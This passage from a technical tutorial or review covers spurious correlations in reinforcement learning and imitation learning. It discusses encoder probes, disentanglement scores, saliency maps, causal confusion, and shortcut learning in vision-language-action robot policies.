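The three encoders look almost equally good on correlated data. On uncorrelated data, the flexible probe identifies the encoder that lost the length, and the linear probe identifies the one that mixed length with colour. The last column comes from a probe trained only on blue poles, so it could not learn to use colour as a clue. It succeeds on green poles only if the encoder represents length the same way for both colours.

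A probe for one feature can borrow from the other even when the representation contains both. In Funke and colleagues' linear example, the ordinary predictor's two estimates were more strongly correlated than the true quantities were. A designer can check a probe for this by predicting both length and colour and comparing the correlation between the predictions with the correlation between the labels.

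Because most disentanglement scores assume independent features, Funke and colleagues propose measuring disentanglement by predictive performance under a correlation shift. For a control agent, this means training a second probe on correlated data and testing it on the rare combinations. The probe trained on uncorrelated data measures what the representation contains, while the second measures which feature a simple learner tends to use. If only the second performs poorly, the representation contains length but colour is easier to use, and a new policy trained on the same correlated data would probably repeat the old one's mistake.

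A probe does not test what the policy does with the information. The separate encoder scores 100% in every column, but its agent fails on every rare combination. An untrained encoder may also preserve enough of the image for a probe to succeed, so the designer should probe one as a baseline.

### Retraining the policy over a frozen encoder

Another way to test whether an encoder is good enough is to train a new policy on it. The designer freezes the encoder, starts a new actor and critic from random weights with an empty replay buffer, and trains them with all four combinations equally common. Every loss that would update the encoder has to be off, including auxiliary losses such as CMID's. The actor and buffer are replaced because the old actor would start out following the colour rule and the old buffer contains the correlated data.

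The result is easiest to interpret as part of a set of four agents, with every test covering the four combinations separately:

| Encoder trained on | Policy trained on | What the agent shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated data | Correlated data | The size of the original fault |
| Correlated data | Uncorrelated data | Whether a new policy can repair it |
| Uncorrelated data | Correlated data | Whether a policy comes to rely on colour even with a better encoder |
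| Uncorrelated data | Uncorrelated data | The best return to expect |

To make the comparison fair, the designer should train a new policy over a frozen encoder in all four cases. Suppose the original agent scores 200 on rare combinations and the agent in the last row scores 820. If the agent in the second row scores 780, the old encoder held nearly everything a policy needs. If it scores 300, the encoder is the likely problem, though the new policy may also have trained badly. A flexible probe can help distinguish these two causes. If it recovers the length easily, that would suggest the problem is the policy's training.

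Success in the second row shows that any mixing of length and colour in the representation need not prevent good control once the colour rule no longer leads to reward in training. It doesn't show that the representation encodes the two separately.

### A large study of frozen encoders

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) used frozen encoders on a much larger scale to find out which properties of a representation predict success outside the training distribution (out of distribution, or OOD). They trained 240 encoders on images of a three-jointed robot finger and a coloured cube. Each encoder was part of a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short vector, here of ten numbers, and a second network reconstructs the image from it. They then used SAC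 to train 11,520 policies that took the encoders' output as input, 9,600 for reaching a cube and 1,920 for pushing one to a target.

The encoders had learned from cubes in eight colours, and the policies trained on four of them. The tests used the other four colours, colours that were new to the encoder as well, a sphere in place of the cube, and a real robot. Träuble and colleagues compared the policies' rewards with several measures of the representation:

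- **Reconstruction.** Encoders that reconstructed images well led to better rewards in training and on colours that only the policy had not met. This measure did not predict reward on colours new to the encoder.
- **Ordinary probes.** The accuracy of a small neural network in predicting the position of the cube and other features followed the same pattern. A probe built from decision trees did not predict reward under either shift, which suggests using a probe with the same architecture as the policy.
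- **Probes under the same shift.** Träuble and colleagues also trained probes on some colours and tested them on others. For colours new to the encoder, these scores were the best predictors of reward, and they also helped to identify policies that would work on the real robot.
- **Disentanglement.** On the reaching task, some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with reward on colours new to the policy. The link disappeared once Träuble and colleagues compared encoders with similar probe accuracy.

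The third result matters most for a correlation-shift test, because it supports probing an encoder under the shift of interest before training policies on it. The reaching task took about 1,000 times as much computing as training a probe. For coloured cartpole, the matching probe would train on common combinations and be scored on rare ones, which is the measure Funke and colleagues propose. It is unknown whether probe scores would predict returns as well there, because the robot study tested new colours and a new shape, not new combinations.

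The same difference limits the result on disentanglement. The cube's colour was random in every training episode and did not indicate the cube's position, so the policies had no reason to use it. Separating colour from position could matter more when colour is a useful clue. Träuble and colleagues also penalised large weights in the policy's first layer, which should have helped the policy pick out individual components. The penalty improved performance on new colours but gave the disentangled encoders no clear advantage.

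Using a pretrained encoder is not a reliable fix on its own. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares pretrained encoders with encoders trained from scratch, using agents that learn a model of their environment. The pretrained encoders did worse on the Control Suite tasks outside the training distribution, even though some had been trained on large, varied image collections.

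### Why standard disentanglement scores miss the mixing

Standard scores are designed for independent true features, and they can be low for a perfect representation when the features are correlated. One common score, the mutual information gap, is the difference between the largest and second-largest amounts of information that individual components share with a feature, divided by the feature's uncertainty. For the separate encoder on uncorrelated data, the length component shares 1 bit with length and the colour component shares none, so the score is 1. At a correlation strength of 0.95, the colour component shares 0.71 bits with length, and the score falls to 0.29 although the encoder is the same.

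Scoring on uncorrelated data avoids this problem, but others remain. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 VAEs on three sets of images, most of them with one pair of features correlated. The main study compared six methods designed to produce disentangled representations. Träuble and colleagues found no clear relation between correlation strength and the standard scores, whether they computed them on correlated or uncorrelated images.

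A score for individual pairs of features did reveal the mixing. It measures how strongly two features depend on the same components, so a higher value means they are harder to separate. The table compares the strongest correlation used with no correlation on all three sets.

| Images | Correlated pair | Score with correlation | Score without | Typical other pair, with correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
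| Shapes3D | Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites | Orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D | Two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large for Shapes3D and modest for the other two. Träuble and colleagues partly attribute the failure of the standard scores to averaging. Six features form 15 pairs, so mixing in one pair barely affects the overall average. When they computed the scores for the two correlated features alone, only one clearly tracked the mixing. Another would be perfect for any linear mixture of the true features, including the mixed encoder if a second component were added to complete it.

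They also proved that this kind of training favours mixing features. A VAE assumes that its components are independent. If each component stood for one true feature, the model would generate combinations as often as if the features were independent, so it would produce too many long green poles, which are rare in the data. A model that mixes the features can match how often each combination occurs, so it fits the data better. The proof applies to VAEs, and an encoder that learns from reward is trained on a different objective.

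In the Shapes3D models, the mixed components still contained both features. In the model that Träuble and colleagues examined most closely, one component followed the line along which size and viewing angle rose together, and another recorded departures from that line. The model encoded combinations absent from its training data by extending the same pattern. A linear correction fitted to 100 labelled images reduced the average score for size and viewing angle from 0.38 to 0.17. Colour was harder to correct because it has no natural order. With 1,000 labelled images and a small neural network, the score for colour and size fell from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and viewing angle fell only from 0.25 to 0.20.

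A simulator provides such labels automatically, so a designer could try the same correction on an agent's encoder. The correction can only work if the encoder has kept information about the length. A VAE has to keep whatever it needs to reconstruct the image, but training puts much less pressure on an agent's encoder to keep the length if the agent does well by following colour.

### Saliency maps

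Dunion and colleagues cite the problem with standard scores as their reason for inspecting CMID's representation by eye. They used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a network's output. Their method, integrated gradients, compares the image $x$ with a baseline image $x'$. For an output $F$, such as one component of the representation, pixel value $i$ receives the attribution

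$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The formula adds up the output's sensitivity to that pixel as the baseline gradually changes into the image. The attributions for all pixels sum to $F(x)-F(x')$.

Dunion and colleagues mapped which parts of the image each of the 56 components responded to in a trained SVEA encoder and a trained CMID encoder on cartpole, using a black image as the baseline. Single SVEA components responded to many parts of the image, while some CMID components concentrated on individual parts. Dunion and colleagues describe some of these CMID components as focusing on the length of the pole.

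The maps support the claim that CMID's components are more localised, but they are weak evidence that CMID separated length from colour. The same pixels show both features, so a component that records the pole's length could highlight the pole just as one that records its colour would.

The black baseline causes another problem. Where a pixel value is zero in both the image and the baseline, the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is zero, and so is the attribution. A pure blue pole has no green in it, so the map cannot show that a component responds to the absence of green. Dunion and colleagues also plotted absolute values, which hides whether a pixel raised or lowered the output. Their maps come from one image and one trained encoder per agent. The maps explain the encoder's outputs, not the agent's actions, so a component that doesn't affect the actions can look as important as one that does.

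The designer can address most of these limits by averaging attribution maps over many poses and all the training runs, making maps for the action as well as the components, and using the same pose with the pole in the other colour as the baseline. With this baseline, every pixel outside the pole gets an attribution of zero, and the attributions for each component add up to the change caused by repainting the pole. This total should be near zero for a component that records only length. The images halfway between blue and green may be unfamiliar to the encoder, which can distort how the map divides the total among pixels, but the total depends only on the two real images.

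## Applying the test to robot policies trained on demonstrations

Many robot policies learn by imitation instead of trial and error. A person or a trained program performs the task, and the learner gets a recording of what the robot observed and did. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats this as a prediction problem. Given a set $\mathcal D$ of observations and expert actions, it searches for the policy that minimises

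$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(o,a)\in\mathcal D}\ell\big(\pi(o),a\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. There is no reward.

An imitator learns only from recorded demonstrations, so any correlation in them is fixed before training starts. At a correlation strength of 0.95, a reinforcement learning agent keeps encountering new episodes with rare combinations, but an imitator has only the recorded ones, which number two in a set of 40 demonstrations, however long it trains. Its training data also doesn't show the consequences of its own mistakes. However, the designer can set the frequency of every combination exactly by choosing which demonstrations to record or keep.

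### The previous action as a cue

Imitation also creates its own correlation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light and get a low training error, but on the road it brakes only if the light is already on. If the dashboard is hidden, the policy has to watch for pedestrians, and it drives better.

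The previous action is a cue of this kind in almost any control task, because experts tend to act smoothly. If an expert changes its action at one time step in 20, a policy that always repeats the previous action will match the expert at 95% of the recorded steps. But when the policy controls the robot, the previous action is its own, so it repeats its first action for the whole episode.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar (a car that has to build up speed to leave a valley), a simulated one-legged hopper with continuous actions, and three Atari games. One policy received the previous action as an extra input or, in the Atari games, as a symbol drawn on the screen. A comparison policy received random noise in place of the extra input, or the unchanged screen. Both policies had the same architecture and were trained on the same demonstrations. The comparison policies approached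 the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely.

Held-out demonstrations contain the same correlation as the training data, so prediction error on them cannot show whether a policy depends on it. Both kinds of policy had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, and in the game Pong the policy with the extra cue had lower error but also lower reward. De Haan and colleagues also cite another group's driving experiment, in which adding the car's past positions improved predictions on held-out data but raised the average number of collisions from 3.4 to 6.5.

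When a policy trained on demonstrations errs, it soon reaches states the expert avoided. This changes the frequencies of individual feature values as well as the correlations between them, so it is not a correlation shift in the strict sense. Unlike the shift in coloured cartpole, which the designer creates, this one results from the policy's own behaviour.

### Why passive statistics miss the cue, and how trials find it

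De Haan and colleagues tried to use conditional mutual information to find the misleading input in MountainCar, where two inputs influence the expert and the third, the previous action, does not.

| Input | Information about the expert's action (bits) | The same, given the previous state and action |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second true cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action | 0.654 | 0.027 |

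Neither column singles out the previous action. The values in the last column are all close to zero because the previous state and action almost determine the current state, so each input adds little information. CMID has the same problem with features that never change during an episode, such as a pole's colour.

To remedy this, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act on different subsets of the inputs, as Gajcin and Dusparic do. They then run the policy in the environment with different subsets, fit a linear model that predicts the return from the subset, and favour the subsets with high predicted returns. On MountainCar and the hopper, this method found the correct inputs within tens of episodes.

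The method assumes that each input carries one feature. Mixing the MountainCar inputs by a random rotation lowered the reward after 30 trial episodes from −137 to −145. For a variant that queries the expert instead of running trial episodes, the reward fell from −140 to −165. A disentangled representation therefore helped, though the first difference is small.

Later work on this problem needs less interaction or none. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with the previous action and trains only on recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) decide which inputs to hide by changing the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert. Like the subset search, the method needs a disentangled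 representation.

### How separate collections create shortcuts

Large robot datasets combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. A policy can therefore learn to recognise the laboratory and do what robots usually do there. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three reached for a can of coke, a task from a different part of the collection.

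Tests on robot policies divide factors into relevant ones, $u$, and irrelevant ones, $v$, as tests on control agents do. In robot data, object positions and instructions are usually relevant, while viewpoints and backgrounds are irrelevant. A policy has learned a shortcut if its actions depend on $v$ as well as $u$, which can happen when the two are correlated in training.

Xing and colleagues argue that such correlations can arise even if $u$ and $v$ are independent within every sub-dataset. The sub-dataset then acts as a hidden common cause, like the two workshops in the pole example. They measure the link by normalised mutual information. For two sub-datasets of equal size with no object positions or viewpoints in common, it is

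$$\frac{2I(u;v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4},\qquad C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2),$$

where $H$ is entropy and the subscripts refer to the two sub-datasets. With one position and one viewpoint in each, $C=0$ and the link is perfect. With eight equally common viewpoints in each, $C=6$ and the value falls to 0.4.

The fall comes entirely from the denominator. The mutual information stays at 1 bit because any viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset. Diversity may make the shortcut harder to learn, since the policy has to group eight viewpoints instead of memorising one, but the viewpoint remains just as informative about the task.

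Xing and colleagues also state an upper bound on the normalised mutual information for overlapping sub-datasets, which falls to zero when every value occurs in both. The bound is wrong as stated. Suppose 95% of one sub-dataset shows the first of two objects and, independently, 95% of it comes from the left camera. The other sub-dataset has the same shares for the second object and the right camera. Both objects and both cameras occur in both sub-datasets, so the bound is zero. In the combined data, however, 90.5% of recordings pair the first object with the left camera or the second with the right, and object and camera have 0.55 bits of mutual information, so a few recordings with the opposite pairings leave most of the correlation in place. The proof holds only if each shared value is equally common in both sub-datasets.

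The sub-datasets in the actual collection have little overlap of any kind. Only 165 of its 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset. Xing and colleagues also found that images differ more between sub-datasets than instructions do. They suggest that this makes viewpoint the easier cue, because in a simple linear model the factor that varies more gets larger weight updates at the start of training.

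### Controlled tests with two viewpoints

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm moves a bowl onto a plate. One sub-dataset paired one range of camera angles with one set of bowl positions, and the other paired a different range with different positions. They then tested the policies with the pairs swapped. Human raters watched each trial and scored it 1 if the robot clearly carried out the task that went with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

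The experiments used three policies trained on demonstrations. One had no language input, and the other two were vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on models that learned from images and text. One of these two, $\pi_0$, had already been trained on a large body of robot data. All three policies relied completely on viewpoint in some settings. Widening the range of viewpoints in each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced this reliance and eventually raised the success rate on the swapped pairs above zero. The policies stopped following the viewpoint before they could do the swapped tasks. Adding more bowl positions helped the two vision-language-action models but not the policy without language input.

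These experiments show the direction of each effect but not how common shortcuts are, because Xing and colleagues chose the settings to find the point where each policy's behaviour changed. Diversity and distance are also hard to separate here, since widening both ranges around fixed centres brings their edges closer together.

More variety can also make results worse. One model's success on the test pairs fell to zero when the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten, with each of ten tasks given its own viewpoint. The change replaced a loose pairing between two groups of tasks and two viewpoints with an exact pairing between each task and its viewpoint.

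The real-robot version used two cameras, two objects and 20 demonstrations of each pairing. Both objects were on the table in every demonstration, so their presence didn't indicate which one to move. The instruction specified the object, but in training it could also be predicted from which camera was used. Xing and colleagues then fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on the original data and on two extended versions.

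| Fine-tuning data for $\pi_0$ | Average shortcut score | Success on swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairings | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked even though the data still lacked the swapped pairs. If this object made up half of each sub-dataset, the mutual information between object and camera would have fallen only from 1 bit to 0.5. But each camera now appeared with two different instructions, so the policy could no longer predict the action from the viewpoint alone. Once it used the instruction to recognise the third object, it could apparently do the same for the other two.

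With ten trials for each of the two swapped pairs, the three success rates correspond to 4, 15 and 11 successes out of 20. The improvement with the third object is too large to plausibly be due to chance, while the improvement with generated images is borderline. A further run with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original pairs would show whether the amount of data contributed.

Xing and colleagues also cut objects out of some images and pasted them into others, which broke a correlation between object, background and camera. The shortcut score fell from 1.0 in simulation and from 0.8 on the real robot. In simulation they measured only the shortcut score, so that result does not show that the robot completed more tasks.

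### Choosing demonstrations by their effect on failures

These changes to the data require the designer to know which features are correlated. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents a method that starts from the robot's failures instead. The method and its tests first appeared in *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025).

Their Bookshelf task tests a spurious correlation on a real robot arm. The robot has to take a target book off a shelf. If another book lies on top, the robot should pull vertically so that the upper book doesn't fall. Otherwise, it should pull horizontally. The demonstrations contain equal numbers of the two pulls, but each occurs more often with one background colour. White usually goes with the horizontal pull. In the test, the background is always white, and the number and positions of the other books vary slightly.

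The method, called CUPID, estimates how much each demonstration contributed to success or failure:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Run it 25 times and give each run $\tau$ a return $R(\tau)$ of 1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. For each action $a'$ that the robot took in state $s'$, estimate how much more likely the policy would have been to take it if a recorded step $(s,a)$ had counted for more in training. This quantity, the influence $\Psi_a$, comes from the gradients of the trained network, so it needs no retraining.
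4. Score each demonstration $\xi$ by

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb E_\tau\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a run.

5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and train again.

A demonstration scores lower if it made the actions in failed runs more likely. In Bookshelf, the lowest scores went mainly to horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Removing the lowest-ranked half of the demonstrations left a more balanced set, and success rose from 44% to 84%. Two rankings that accounted for demonstration quality placed the steadier horizontal pulls higher and brought negligible gains, so training on fewer demonstrations does not explain the improvement. A third method, which learned to tell successful states from failed ones, identified the stacked book rather than the background as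 the cause of failure.

The test runs each policy 25 times, so the rates correspond to 11 and 21 successes. The 95% intervals are about 27% to 63% and 65% to 94%. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. These intervals also do not account for differences between training runs.

The fixed white background also limits the conclusion, because it changes how often each background occurs as well as the pairing, and leaves half of the combinations untested. After the selection, the policy might still pull vertically in front of the other background when no book is stacked on top. Success rates for all four combinations would show whether it does. CUPID also needs examples of failures like those in the test before it can trace them to demonstrations, so the 84% is not a zero-shot result, unlike the scores that Xing and colleagues report for swapped pairs.

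### Tests of vision-language-action models in 2026

A vision-language-action model suits a correlation-shift test because the instruction is separate from the image, so the designer can create a new combination by keeping the scene and changing the words. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, did this with two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. They tested seven models at three distances between the viewpoints. They counted a run as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl paired with the viewpoint than to the bowl specified in the instruction.

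Models trained on the same data behaved very differently, so the dataset alone does not determine the outcome. SmolVLA, a small model, took no shortcuts and had some success on the swapped pairs at every distance. Replacing the pretrained vision-language model inside it generally made results worse. The replacement with the highest average score on general benchmarks had a low success rate and took many shortcuts, which suggests that benchmark scores are a poor guide to choosing a model.

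Gerigk and colleagues also found a way to predict shortcuts without running the robot. Let $h$ be the model's internal representation of the action it is about to take on a swapped pair. Let $c_{\text{task}}$ be its average representation for the training pair with the same instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ the average for the training pair with the same viewpoint. The action margin is

$$m=\frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}.$$

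The measure is positive when the representation is closer to that of the task suggested by the viewpoint. Across the 21 combinations of model and distance, its rank correlation with the shortcut rate was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. Blocking one source of information at a time showed that images push the representation towards the shortcut in the early layers of the network. The instruction corrects this in later layers in SmolVLA, but in models that take shortcuts its effect is weak or in the wrong direction. A probe of the early layers alone could therefore make a sound policy look faulty.

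Gerigk and colleagues propose task scrubbing, which trains a classifier to predict the task from the image features and trains the image pathway to make the task harder to predict. They report that it improved results on swapped pairs in simulation and on real robots, and often removed the shortcut. Removing all task information from the image features would probably remove useful information too, since object positions can differ between tasks. They do not aim for complete removal, but expect the constant changes to the image features to make the instruction a more consistent signal during training.

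Other recent tests break different pairings. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests new combinations of colours and positions that each appeared in training. Because "red" was paired with a downward movement in training, the word alone could send the arm down even when the red object was at the top. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) describe policies that respond to a familiar noun with the action it was paired with in training, even after the verb changes. They warn that more demonstrations of the same kind can raise success without removing these shortcuts.

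Tests that only add new appearances don't measure how a policy performs when correlations break. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of test in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. Their method reduced reliance on shortcuts in a test that crosses tasks and viewpoints. It also averaged 69.1% success on LIBERO-Plus, 11.4 percentage points above the strongest competitor, but LIBERO-Plus measures robustness to visual changes, so that result is not evidence about broken correlations.

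| Source | What went together in training | What the test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Viewpoint and task | The pairing |
| Gerigk and colleagues | Viewpoint and instruction | The pairing |
| *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* | Colour word and direction of movement | The pairing |
| Agia and colleagues, Bookshelf | Background and direction of pull | The pairing and the frequency of each background |
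| Kim and colleagues, crossed test | Task and viewpoint | The pairing |
| Kim and colleagues, LIBERO-Plus | No particular pair | Visual conditions |

### Which lessons carry back to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers could try a remedy similar to the third object when the rare combinations are unavailable. In coloured cartpole, a designer could keep long poles blue and short poles green but add a medium-length pole in both colours. Colour would no longer identify the pole, so the agent would have more reason to use length. The remedy may be weaker in cartpole because a policy could learn to recognise the medium pole and still use colour for the other two, and because no instruction names the pole.

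The results on sub-datasets also matter for agents that train in several simulators or on pooled experience. Combining sources can create a correlation that is absent from each one, so the designer should count combinations in the combined data.

The previous-action problem mostly does not affect agents that learn by acting. An agent that keeps repeating its own action earns a low return during training, so training discourages the repetition. De Haan and colleagues similarly found that generative adversarial imitation learning, which practises in the environment while learning to resemble the expert, did about as well whether or not it was given the previous action, although on the hopper it needed roughly 1,500 episodes.

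Practice helps only with correlations that the agent's actions can break. A cartpole agent can change how it pushes the cart but not the colour of the pole, so colour predicts length equally well whatever the agent does.

Selecting data by influence would also need changes. CUPID assumes a fixed set of demonstrations that the designer can score, prune and reuse. A reinforcement learning agent collects new data as its policy changes, so an early episode affects both the network's weights and the episodes collected later. Removing that episode from the replay buffer would undo only part of its effect. The method would transfer more easily to offline reinforcement learning, where the dataset is fixed.
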